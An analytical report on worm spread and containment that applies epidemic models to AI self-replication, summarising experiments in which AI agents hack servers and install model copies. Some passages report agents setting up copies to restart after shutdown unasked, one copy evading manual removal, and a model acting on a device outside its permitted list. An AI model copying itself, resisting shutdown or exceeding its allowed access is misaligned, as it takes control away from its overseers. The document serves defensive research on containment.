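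Several countries had set up national centres to tell people that their machines were infected and help clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than others. Service providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Ignoring it was probably a mistake, because machines that nobody had cleaned were open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses with GameoverZeus infections also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6% when the comparison was made day by day.

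The 77-week figure reflects the net decline, after any reinfections, so the true removal rate was at least a little higher. Infected machines are also hard to count because home connections change their addresses. In August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red over two weeks, but only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses hour by hour, which misses machines that are switched off but shows the trend fairly well.

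They also tried the standard epidemic equations but abandoned them. The version without reinfection fitted reasonably well, even though they knew that Conficker reinfections had been a serious problem for some companies. In some countries, quite different parameter values fitted equally well. They thought such a model could still be used to predict an outbreak, but that no conclusions could be drawn from its parameters. They instead used an S-curve up to the peak and a constant rate of decline afterwards, which fitted every country closely.

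### How fast do organisations patch now?

Recent figures mostly cover companies and public bodies, and they measure how quickly organisations fix known vulnerabilities, which is related to, but not the same as, how quickly they would remove a worm. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, in 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the data cover more than 13,000 organisations and that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

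The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records from four years. Qualys's own account, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), gives a median of nine days from detecting a vulnerability to closing it. Verizon's median is 43 days, probably because the two figures count different things. Qualys counts each occurrence of a flaw on each machine, whereas Verizon measures the time to fix a flaw on every affected machine in an organisation. Verizon's measure is usually the more relevant one for estimating containment time.

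Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 35% of its occurrences were still open, up from 27% a year earlier, and about 9% had no prospect of being closed soon. Abbasi attributes the slowdown to volume. The number of occurrences grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the median time to close one held steady. Qualys, which sells automated patching tools, has a commercial interest in its conclusion that only automation can close the gap. Verizon's figures also show the slowdown, though they rest partly on the same data.

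Clean-up time also depends on the kind of fault. Verizon found that companies that supply other companies fixed half of the problems with *multifactor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, in their cloud accounts within a month. They took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. A defender who has to correct the permissions of an AI deployment's accounts may face the slower rate.

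### Why one half-life misleads

In all of these records, some machines get fixed quickly and others hardly at all. A model with a single removal rate can match such data at one point in time and still fit them badly later.

Suppose that 35% of machines remain after 28 days, as in the Qualys data. A uniform half-life of 18.5 days would produce this result, but so would a mixture in which 91% of machines have a half-life of 15.6 days and the other 9% have Conficker's half-life of 77 weeks. The Conficker figure comes from a different population, so the mixture is an illustration, not a forecast.

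| Share of machines remaining | One half-life | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 days | 18 days |
| 35% | 28 days | 28 days |
| 10% | 2 months | 3 months |
| 5% | 11 weeks | 15 months |
| 1% | 4 months | 4.7 years |

The two look the same for the first month, but their times to reach 1% differ by a factor of about fourteen. A constant rate of decline could fit Conficker so well because Asghari and colleagues fitted it to the years after the peak, when the attentive owners had mostly dealt with the worm and the slow group remained.

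The tail affects growth as well as clean-up, because R depends on the average time that a host stays infected. With a uniform half-life of 18.5 days, that average is 27 days. In the mixture it is about 90 days, and the slow 9% of machines account for more than three-quarters of it. If each infected host infects one new host every 60 days, R is 0.44 with the single half-life and the outbreak dies out, but in the mixture R is 1.5 and the outbreak grows. This assumes that new victims belong to the two groups in the same proportions. A defender who measured removal only during the first month could therefore wrongly conclude that a slow outbreak was dying out.

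The mix of quick and slow responders matters much less against worms as fast as Code Red or Slammer, because even the quick responders are far too slow. Moore, Voelker and Savage (2002), in *Quantitative Network Security Analysis*, judged from the Code Red data that administrators could not routinely intervene within 24 hours. A worm that doubles every 25 minutes has time for more than fifty doublings in that period, and Code Red needed fewer than twenty to reach every vulnerable host.

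### Why destructive worms have been rare

Most of the measurements above are from 2001 to 2014, because large worms became uncommon. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle is now obtaining what they call an *elite exploit*. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and an elite one requires no action by the victim, gives the attacker at least administrator rights, and works against more than ten million systems. Their best evidence comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months both WannaCry and NotPetya were using them, so the rest of the work evidently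 took little time. Two worms that depended on the same leak are a small sample, but most of the experts and forecasters Halstead and Righetti surveyed also thought that the exploit was by far the hardest part.

Respondents also considered a scenario in which AI removed this obstacle, so that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months with a freely downloadable model, could develop an elite exploit. The median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage over the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each wave had only 17 to 21 respondents, who had read a draft of the report beforehand, and they disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to launch such worms and how capable mid-level groups are. Halstead and Righetti treat the figures as order-of-magnitude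 estimates.

The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better than its predecessors at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. Their estimates cover only worms that cannot rewrite their own code after release. The survey therefore concerns how often conventional worms might appear and does not cover how fast an AI-driven worm would spread or how long it would last.

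One policy in the survey would give trusted defenders a capable model four months before its public release. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk, but several respondents doubted that four months was enough. The patching data give some support to that doubt. Even if a patch were ready on the first day, the mixture above would leave about 8% of machines vulnerable after four months. For a flaw on ten million machines, 800,000 would still be vulnerable, more than twice as many as Code Red infected.

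## How fast must defenders react to stop a worm?

Owners took days or weeks to patch their machines after Code Red, and no realistic improvement would have made patching fast enough to stop a worm whose infections doubled every 25 minutes. Moore and colleagues therefore favored blocking the worm's traffic automatically, and in *Internet Quarantine* they used simulations to find how quickly and widely the blocking would have to work.

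They varied the reaction time, the strategy (what exactly defenders block) and the deployment (which networks take part). Their standard worm is the simulated Code Red described earlier, in which each infected host sends ten probes per second. They judged a defence by the share of hosts infected after 24 hours, because they thought specialists would need at least that long to develop and distribute a fix. They ran each setting at least 100 times and took the 95th percentile of that share. They call a defence completely effective if this figure is no more than 1%, meaning that the worm stays within that limit in 95 outbreaks out of 100.

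The first simulations assume an ideal deployment, in which every uninfected machine takes part and all receive each warning at the same time.

### Blocking machines one at a time

One strategy is to blacklist infected machines. When defenders detect one, they send its address to everyone, who then ignores its traffic. Defenders don't need to know how the worm works, but they have to detect each infected machine separately, so the reaction time T restarts with each infection.

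In the simulations a blacklist was completely effective if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. That number follows from the contact rate. Early in an outbreak an infected host causes β new infections per hour, so it causes βT of them before the block takes effect. The reproduction number is therefore R = βT, and the outbreak dies out if

T < 1/β

With β at 3.0 per hour, the threshold reaction time, 1/β, is 20 minutes. An infected host sends about 11,930 probes in that time, which is the scan limit that Sellke and colleagues derived, so the two results are the same condition expressed in time and in probes. If defenders react faster than this, an outbreak that starts with one host reaches 1/(1 − R) hosts on average, where R is the average number of hosts each infected host infects. A 15-minute reaction gives an R of 0.75, which would limit this worm to about four hosts on average.

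Detection times vary from machine to machine, but *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms* (Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2006) shows that the threshold depends only on their mean. The outbreak shrinks if β times the mean detection time is below 1. A few slow detections can therefore let the worm spread even if most are fast. If defenders block 90% of infected machines after five minutes and the rest after four hours, the mean is 28.5 minutes and the worm spreads.

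Under Moore and colleagues' own model, a reaction slower than 20 minutes would still leave some vulnerable hosts uninfected, even given unlimited time, although they state that the worm would infect them all. Each infected host stops spreading the worm after T, and each new host infects fewer others than the last as the worm uses up its targets. The final-size equation therefore applies, and it gives the share of vulnerable hosts eventually infected as about 37% for a 25-minute reaction, 58% for 30 minutes (R = 1.5), 80% for 40 minutes and 99.7% for two hours. Their statement is nearly right for slow reactions but badly wrong close to the threshold. When R is 1.5, an outbreak from a single host also has a 42% chance of dying out before it spreads widely.

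A worm that reaches 58% of hosts is still a disaster, but the correction matters to anyone deciding whether a modest improvement is worth paying for. Cutting the reaction time from 30 minutes to 25 would spare about 76,000 machines, while the all-or-nothing view implies that it would spare none.

### Filtering the worm everywhere at once

The other strategy is to recognise the worm itself. Defenders extract a *signature*, a pattern that appears in the worm's traffic, and every participant drops any packet that contains it. One signature stops all copies, including those on machines that nobody has detected yet. (For AI agents, the rough counterparts of the two strategies are ending sessions one by one and revoking something that all of them need.)

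With filtering, reaction time is measured only once, from the first infection. The worm spreads unhindered until the filter takes effect and then stops. Moore and colleagues found that reacting within two hours was completely effective, which is six times as long as the blacklist allows. This is consistent with the S-curve, in which an average outbreak from one host passes 1% after about two hours and forty minutes. The two-hour limit leaves room for outbreaks that start unusually fast.

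Filtering does not clean infected machines. After two hours, about 400 machines on average would be infected and still sending probes, and the worm would resume spreading if someone switched the filter off too early. Filtering also depends on the worm looking the same everywhere. Moore and colleagues note that against a *polymorphic* worm, which keeps changing its own code, defenders might need a separate signature for every infected host. Filtering would then work no better than a blacklist.

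### Deadlines for faster worms

Both deadlines are easier to apply to other outbreaks when expressed in doubling times. When nothing removes infected hosts, β equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so 1/β is 1.44 doubling times. Defenders who block machines one at a time have that long to block each one, regardless of how many machines are vulnerable. Defenders who filter have until the worm reaches the largest number of infections they can accept. If the worm starts from one host and they can accept infections on 1% of 360,000 hosts, they have nearly twelve doubling times.

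| Worm | Doubling time | Time to block each host | Time to filter everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, as simulated | 14 min | 20 min | 2.7 hours |
| Code Red, as observed | 25 min | 36 min | 4.9 hours |
| Simulated worm, 100 probes per second | 1.4 min | 2 min | 16 min |
| Slammer | 8.5 s | 12 s | 81 s |

The last column is for an average outbreak that starts from one host, with a limit of 1%. To stay within that limit in 95% of outbreaks, defenders must react about one and a half doubling times sooner. The real Code Red worm spread more slowly than the simulated one, so defenders probably had nearly twice the well-known 20 minutes to react.

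For the worm with 100 probes per second, Moore and colleagues report that defenders must react within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering to hold infection to 10%. The 18 minutes fits the equations well, but the 3 minutes is too long, because it makes R about 1.5, which again leads to 58% infected. The limit for 10% is just over 2 minutes. They may have read the 3-minute figure off a graph with logarithmic axes. Later they give the same 18 minutes for an infection of 1%, which looks like a mistake, since an average outbreak passes 1% after 16 minutes.

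Against a worm that sends 1,000 probes per second, defenders have to start filtering within two minutes, which is too fast for any human committee. To spare most hosts from Slammer, sites would have had to react within about a minute instead of an hour.

### Gaps in coverage

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They used routing data for the day of the Code Red outbreak to build a map of the Internet with 11,582 separately run networks, then added 338,652 of the machines that Code Red had infected. For each deployment, they calculated coverage, defined here as the share of paths between vulnerable machines that pass through a filter.

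When defenders took two hours to react to the Code Red-like worm, filtering at the edge of 75% of customer networks still left more than 25% of hosts infected. About the same share of hosts were outside the participating networks, so filtering seems to have protected the networks that installed it and done little for the others. Filtering by large Internet providers worked much better because they carry other networks' traffic. When the 20 largest filtered, the worm infected only a minority of hosts, and when the 40 largest did, it infected less than 5%.

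Even filtering by the 100 largest providers did not contain the worm when it sent 100 probes per second. The worm reached at least 18% of hosts within 24 hours, even when the filters started in under a second. At 60 probes per second or more, it always reached at least 10% of hosts.

The reason is that filtering some of the paths slows the worm without stopping it. If a share ε of paths stays open, a probe that would have infected a host now gets through with probability ε. The early growth rate after the filter starts is then

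r = εβ

A faster reaction changes how many hosts are infected when this slower growth begins, but it has no effect on the growth itself.

Moore and colleagues attribute the 18% to a leak of 0.3%, because the top 100 providers cover 99.7% of paths between hosts. But in their own table, 99.7% is the figure for pairs of networks, and the figure for pairs of hosts is 98.9%. A worm infects hosts, so the relevant leak is 1.1%, almost four times as large. With a 0.3% leak, this worm would double every eight hours and grow about eightfold in a day. With a 1.1% leak, it would double every 2.2 hours and grow about 1,800-fold in a day.

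Even 1,800-fold growth from one host falls far short of 18%, which is about 61,000 hosts. The gap probably arises because the open paths are not spread evenly. The table gives coverage of only 99.3% when every network filters, presumably because traffic between two machines in the same network does not pass through the border filters. Inside a network that held 5% of all vulnerable hosts, for example, the worm could still grow at 5% of its original rate and double every half hour. Using the average leak therefore underestimates growth, for the same reason that using the average number of links does.

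Partial filtering is still very useful if somebody is also cleaning machines. If γ is the removal rate, the outbreak shrinks once εβ is smaller than γ, so defenders need coverage of at least 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number without filtering. The same formula gives the share of machines that owners have to patch in advance. But in the real Code Red outbreak, even if owners had cleaned machines as fast as they ever patched them, with a half-life of nine days, R would have been about 500 and defenders would have needed to cover 99.8% of paths.

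### Slowing the worm down

A filter can't block a new worm until it has a signature for it. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* proposes limiting a machine's connections to new machines, which requires no signature. An infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one contacts new machines slowly and mostly returns to those it has used recently. The limit should therefore slow a worm and hardly disturb the user.

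If every machine could contact only one new address per second, the simulated Code Red would spread at a tenth of its usual rate, with infections doubling every 2.3 hours. It would infect about 1,400 vulnerable hosts on average after a day, instead of all of them, and most of them by the end of the second day. The limit lowers β but doesn't remove machines from the outbreak, so growth stays exponential and the delay helps only if defenders use it. If only three-quarters of machines had the limit, the worm would still grow at about a third of its original rate.

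In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) tested a stricter version on a real worm. Their program held excess connections in a queue and cut the machine off completely once 100 were waiting. It stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after a single connection got out. A test worm that attempted 20 connections per second was stopped after about five seconds, having made five connections. They also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines, ten times for each level of coverage. Without the program, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes, and installing it on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. Installing it on three-quarters of them held the worm to about half the network over the same period, and installing it on all of them prevented any spread.

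The complete success at full coverage came from the cut-off, which is a very fast automatic form of blocking. The scan limit of Sellke and colleagues has a similar effect. It caps the number of distinct addresses each host can contact over weeks or months. With a limit of 10,000, they calculate a 99% chance that Code Red would have infected fewer than 360 hosts. Traffic records from a large laboratory suggested that ordinary users would rarely notice the limit.

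Slow worms are harder to catch because a detector has to tolerate occasional failed connections from healthy machines. A worm that keeps its failures close to that level can run for a long time. Ganesh and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker picks the scanning rate and the defender picks the detection rule. In simulations based on traffic from 600 corporate machines, a worm scanning at the slow rate that worked best for the attacker still infected a significant part of the network when detection on each machine used only that machine's traffic. Pooling evidence between machines limited the worm's spread further.

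Rate limits also work well with slower defences. In *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues simulated 1,000 machines in 100 domains whose gateways could limit connections, share alerts, or do both. Against a fast random worm, alerts alone triggered blocking only after about 80% of machines were infected, and limits alone merely delayed the worm. Together they contained it, because the limits gave the alerts time to arrive. The limits did nothing against a worm that already scanned at the permitted rate, and very little against one that sent 90% of its probes inside its own domain, where they never crossed a gateway. Unlike real detectors, the simulated gateways also never missed an infection attempt.

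### Quarantine that tolerates false alarms

Reactions within seconds have to be automatic, and automatic detectors make mistakes. Zou and colleagues (2003) proposed accepting these mistakes and limiting the disruption each one causes. Their system isolates any machine that looks suspicious and releases it after a short fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it.

Suppose an infected machine runs for 1/λ seconds on average before the detector notices it, and then spends T seconds in quarantine. It is free to spread for only a fraction 1/(1 + λT) of the time, and the contact rate falls to

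β′ = β/(1 + λT)

False alarms slow the worm slightly more, because it cannot reach healthy machines while they are in quarantine. Zou and colleagues simulated a worm like Slammer, with detection after five seconds, quarantine for ten seconds, and two false alarms per healthy machine per day. The worm spread at about a third of its normal speed, and each healthy machine spent 20 seconds a day in quarantine.

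With the same detector and no automatic release, R would be about 0.35 and the worm would die out. But at two false alarms per machine per day, 75,000 machines would produce 150,000 wrongful quarantines a day, and staff would have to clear each one by hand. Automatic release after ten seconds makes the system bearable for users but lets the worm keep spreading. A ten-minute quarantine is a possible compromise. It would lengthen the doubling time from about half a minute to about a quarter of an hour, and each healthy machine would spend 20 minutes a day in quarantine.

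Zou and colleagues also point out that a lower contact rate raises the epidemic threshold, so quarantine and clean-up together may stop a worm that neither would stop alone. In their simulation with clean-up, though, staff removed infected machines after 100 seconds on average, far faster than in any recorded outbreak. Even then, R fell only from about 7 to about 2.5, and the worm still spread widely.

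### Worms that patch machines

If a worm can reach every vulnerable machine within hours, another worm could in principle do the same and patch them. Security researchers call this a *white worm*, and several people have written one.

A white worm that spreads no faster than the malicious worm must be released almost immediately to save many machines. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, simulated two equally fast worms on 300,000 vulnerable machines. When they released the white worm after the malicious one had infected 0.01% of machines, it saved less than 3% of them in the median run. A later release had a negligible effect, and even a simultaneous one saved only half. At 0.01%, the malicious worm has 30 machines and the white worm has one, and because both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays near 30 to 1 until no targets are left. The white worm would have to spread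 about 40% faster to catch up. Weaver and Ellis argue that defenders can't count on such an advantage, because the attacker can use the same techniques.

A white worm also has trouble cleaning machines that are already infected, since attackers commonly close the hole they came in through. It can do damage too. Welchia, released in 2003, removed the Blaster worm and installed the missing patch, but it also opened a back door and flooded networks with its scans. In a mailing-list post that August, Weaver (2003) passed on a report that Welchia had made three-quarters of the US Navy and Marine Corps network unusable. Schneier (2005) notes in *Benevolent Worms* that administrators have broken hundreds of machines at once with ordinary update tools. They can switch those tools off when they discover the fault, but they can't do that with a patch that spreads by itself.

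Some designs try to meet the objection that nobody asked the owners. Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems*, model a white worm that enters a device, notifies its owner and then waits. If the owner patches the device, the worm deletes itself. Otherwise it eventually wakes up, spreads for a while, patches the device and then deletes itself. If copies wake at rate a, owners patch at rate u, and active copies finish at rate μ, the white worm's reproduction number is

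R = (β/μ) · a/(a + u)

where β is its own contact rate. The second factor is the share of copies that wake before the owner acts. If owners are as quick as the worm, half of the copies never spread, and β/μ has to be 4 for the worm to protect 80% of devices. So conscientious owners actually slow the white worm down. Teixeira and colleagues estimate that even a version that never waits must have a contact rate higher than the malicious worm's by more than μ to keep the malicious worm from spreading widely. They conclude that a white worm works only if it behaves in the intrusive way that its ethical design was supposed to avoid.

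Waiting for the owner does not solve the legal problem either, because the worm has already broken in. Teixeira and colleagues think this conflicts with the European Union's directive on attacks against information systems, and Weaver and Ellis point out that it is a felony in the United States. A worm released by a government could also cross borders, and another state might treat it as an attack. Schneier (2008), in a second essay, *Benevolent Worms*, argues that patching other people's machines without their consent is wrong, even if the patch is good.

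Weaver and Ellis instead recommend patch management software, which lets an administrator send updates to every machine at once. It can be faster than any worm because it doesn't have to search for its targets, and it reaches only the machines it is meant to reach. However, owners must install it before the outbreak, and it can't reliably fix a machine on which the intruder has already disabled it.

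## How fast can an AI model copy itself from machine to machine?

The deadlines for stopping a worm all depend on its doubling time. Researchers calculated this for Code Red and Slammer from records of real traffic, but no such records exist for AI copies, so estimates have to come from experiments. Three sets of experiments from 2026 suggest doubling times from under an hour to about a week.

### How often does copying succeed?

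Early tests scored the steps of self-replication separately. RepliBench (2025), a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers obtaining computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing the model elsewhere, and keeping access. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks with ten tries at each. The seven models AISI tested could not yet do every part. They were good at dealing with cloud providers, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. AISI cautions that a model could pass every part and still fail to put them together. RepliBench did not measure speed, so it gives no doubling time.

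Palisade Research, a security research lab, then tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a server running a website with a security flaw and install a language model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models in the results are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their weights.

| Model running the agent | Runs refused | Working copies, excluding refusals | Success rate |
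|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4% | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0% | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 16 of 48 | 33% |

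Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year. With 36 runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be from about 65% to 90%. Newer models probably do better.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers link the rise to progress in both hacking and coding. For the Claude models, though, almost all of the improvement was in installing the model after gaining control of the server. Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and had a working copy in 29.

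Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* includes the objection that Palisade deliberately planted the vulnerabilities. Palisade concedes most of this. Each server had one easy flaw and no defences, and the website gave access to login details that real sites rarely expose. The break-in rates are therefore weak evidence of how models would perform against well-defended machines. The installation rates are more useful because they measure what a model can do once it controls a suitable machine, however it got in.

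Whether to count refusals depends on the incident. If someone deliberately releases an open-weight model, they can first train it not to refuse, so the rates without refusals are the right ones. If a model starts copying itself on its own, how often it refuses human requests isn't really relevant. Palisade measured whether models can copy themselves, not whether they would try, and notes that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

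### From one copy to many

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy made another on a server in Finland, which made a third on a server in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, an average of about 54 minutes each. Palisade says one copy usually takes 30 to 60 minutes.

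This measures the generation interval but not the doubling time. Each copy attacked only one server, at an address the researchers had supplied, so the run doesn't show how many other servers a copy would infect if left alone.

Palisade's public simulator uses the measured times and success rates, and assumes that every copy keeps making copies and that targets are unlimited. In one scenario described by The Decoder, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, a doubling time of about 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit.

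The result is easy to reproduce. Suppose every copy makes one attempt after another, each attempt takes a time τ, and a share p of attempts succeed. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1 + p per round, and the doubling time is

d = τ · ln 2/ln(1 + p)

With 45 minutes per attempt and a success rate of 81%, sixteen rounds fit into twelve hours and give about 13,000 copies. Lower success rates change the outcome enormously:

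| Success rate per attempt | Doubling time | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | 53 min | 13,000 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 1.8 hours | 96 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 3 hours | 16 |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third machine in a chain) | 9 hours | 2 or 3 |

A more basic problem with the 81% scenario is that the controlling model ran somewhere else. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights, so in Palisade's tests they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Opus was very good at installing copies of Qwen, but those copies would have only Qwen's abilities when they tried to spread further. If Opus kept attacking and succeeded in 81% of its attacks, while each Qwen copy succeeded in 19%, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. To reach 13,000, Opus would have to either steal its own weights and run them on the captured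 machines or control every copy remotely. If it controlled them remotely, Anthropic could presumably stop the outbreak by cutting off access.

Even 19% may overestimate the success rate in a long chain. Palisade saved the state of machines that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had set up and started new attacks from them. The success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third. The model gained full control of the target in about 95% of these runs, so the failures again mostly came later. Palisade attributes such failures mainly to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context space.

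None of these doubling times includes the search for targets. The simulated Code Red worm spent all its time searching, whereas Palisade's agents already had their targets and spent their time breaking in and installing. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with large enough graphics processors. If that search takes days, shortening the installation from an hour to ten minutes would barely affect the doubling time.

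### The traffic from moving large weights

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer's single packet. Critics quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that moving so much data would look suspicious and the copies need a lot of computing power.

The model's size also limits how fast it can copy itself. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes 16 minutes, which fits within Palisade's measured times. At 100 megabits per second, it takes over two and a half hours, about three times as long as a whole step of the chain from Canada to India.

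Monitoring network traffic is a less reliable way to detect copying than it sounds. Large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, which are also the most likely to own suitable machines. Palisade's agents also moved the weights in several ways, and some downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without anyone suggesting it. A download like this involves no large transfer between the infected machine and its victim. A company that has no reason to download language models could still notice one arriving, so monitoring probably works on ordinary office networks and less well at cloud providers.

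A worm can also avoid most of the transfers by running the model on only a few machines, as the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* does.

### Growth across a whole network

Jonas Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested that worm under conditions closer to a real outbreak, in which many copies could attack many machines at once. Their isolated network had 33 virtual machines: 25 Linux computers, four Windows machines and four small devices such as a printer and a camera. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent from a separate machine and left it alone for seven days.

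Of the 33 machines in the network, the worm on average found a real vulnerability on 31.3, gained administrator rights on 23.1, and had a copy of itself running on 20.4. Guan and colleagues say it gained administrator rights on 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their 73.8% is 23.1 out of the 31.3 machines where the worm had found the vulnerability. The copying continued for 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

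The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Going from one machine to 16 takes four doublings, so the doubling time is roughly 1.25 days. This estimate is rough because the network is too small to show a clear exponential phase. Spreading from one machine to all 33 would take only about five doublings, compared with more than 18 for Code Red, and the worm is already running short of targets after two or three. An S-curve that reaches half of the 33 machines after five days has an early doubling time of one day instead of 1.25, and it predicts about 26 infected machines at the end of the week, when the actual number was about 20.

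Guan and colleagues also describe the growth as linear at first and then slower, so no single doubling time fits it. At a steady three machines a day, going from one machine to two takes eight hours, and going from eight to 16 takes more than two and a half days. Using a doubling time of 1.25 days to predict an outbreak among 10,000 machines would assume an exponential phase that nobody observed.

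The linear growth may partly come from the experiment's setup. All 15 runs shared 30 graphics processors, so each run could make only about ten requests to the model at once, however many machines it had infected. That limit allows a roughly fixed number of attacks per day. In a real outbreak, the worm could gain processing power as it spread, which might speed up growth. But the shared processors also helped the worm at the beginning, because a worm with only one machine able to run the model might have been slower.

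The worm's spread slowed later because some machines were much harder to infect than others. The worm infected one machine on the first attempt in all 15 runs. It infected two others in only one run each, with about 50 attempts in total on each machine. Copies kept retrying the difficult machines, so a failed attack delayed the worm but did not stop it.

The worm would probably spread more slowly in a real company than in the test network, where every machine had a vulnerability, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus or other active defence. However, the worm could use flaws made public after its model's training had ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws from April and May 2026, after the researchers supplied published information about them. The pool of vulnerable machines can therefore grow during an outbreak.

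The figures also count infected machines rather than copies of the AI model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a graphics processor, and in the main runs even those used the shared pool. In a separate test where the agent already had administrator access, it installed both the model and the worm in 22 of 32 attempts. Installing the worm alone worked in 30 of the 32.

In one run, which the team left out of its averages, a file with administrator passwords for the whole network had ended up in the worm's code by mistake. The worm found the file and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand, but they missed one, which still had the passwords and reinfected the network. In two other runs, the worm set up a copy to restart if someone stopped it, although nobody had told it to. A removal rate that counts every stopped process as a removed copy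 could therefore be too optimistic.

### Slow copies on household devices

Graphics processors that can run these models are expensive and fairly rare. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), working at Anthropic, examined whether a model could copy itself without them. They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the individual numbers in the weights) can already do many of the necessary steps, but make mistakes when they have to do all of them in sequence. A 9-billion-parameter model got another small model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

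The researchers also bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a speed of 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, which is less than one word every two seconds. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, the researchers themselves installed the model on the boxes, so the test shows that such a copy can run but doesn't show that it can spread.

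Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to have "a doubling time of days". The estimate seems to come from how fast the boxes generate text. According to another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), setting up one more copy at that speed would take 71 to 150 hours. That is 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of work. If every attempt succeeded and finding new devices took no time, the number of copies would double every three to six days.

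Failed installations would slow the copying. In one of Anthropic's tests, 45% of installation attempts succeeded, rising to up to 84% when each generation passed its debugging notes to the next. Combining these rates with the set-up times in the formula above gives a doubling time of 3.5 to 12 days. This range is rough because the success rates and set-up times come from different tests.

In a separate test of the whole copying process, GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, had to spread a model across eight emulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Every device had a debugging connection open without a password, and the first device already had the software. Zhou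 and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound.

The controlling model, GLM-5.2, is again a problem because it installed a model with only 8 billion parameters, which probably could not have repeated the process. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that a full rogue replicator does not exist yet. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the past rate of improvement continues. That forecast uses a general index of model ability, and a higher score does not translate directly into more successful attacks.

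Saxton tried a much smaller model (1 billion parameters) on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one TV box. The model had a list of three devices it could control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a copy might need 15 boxes because models that fit easily on one may be too unreliable to spread.

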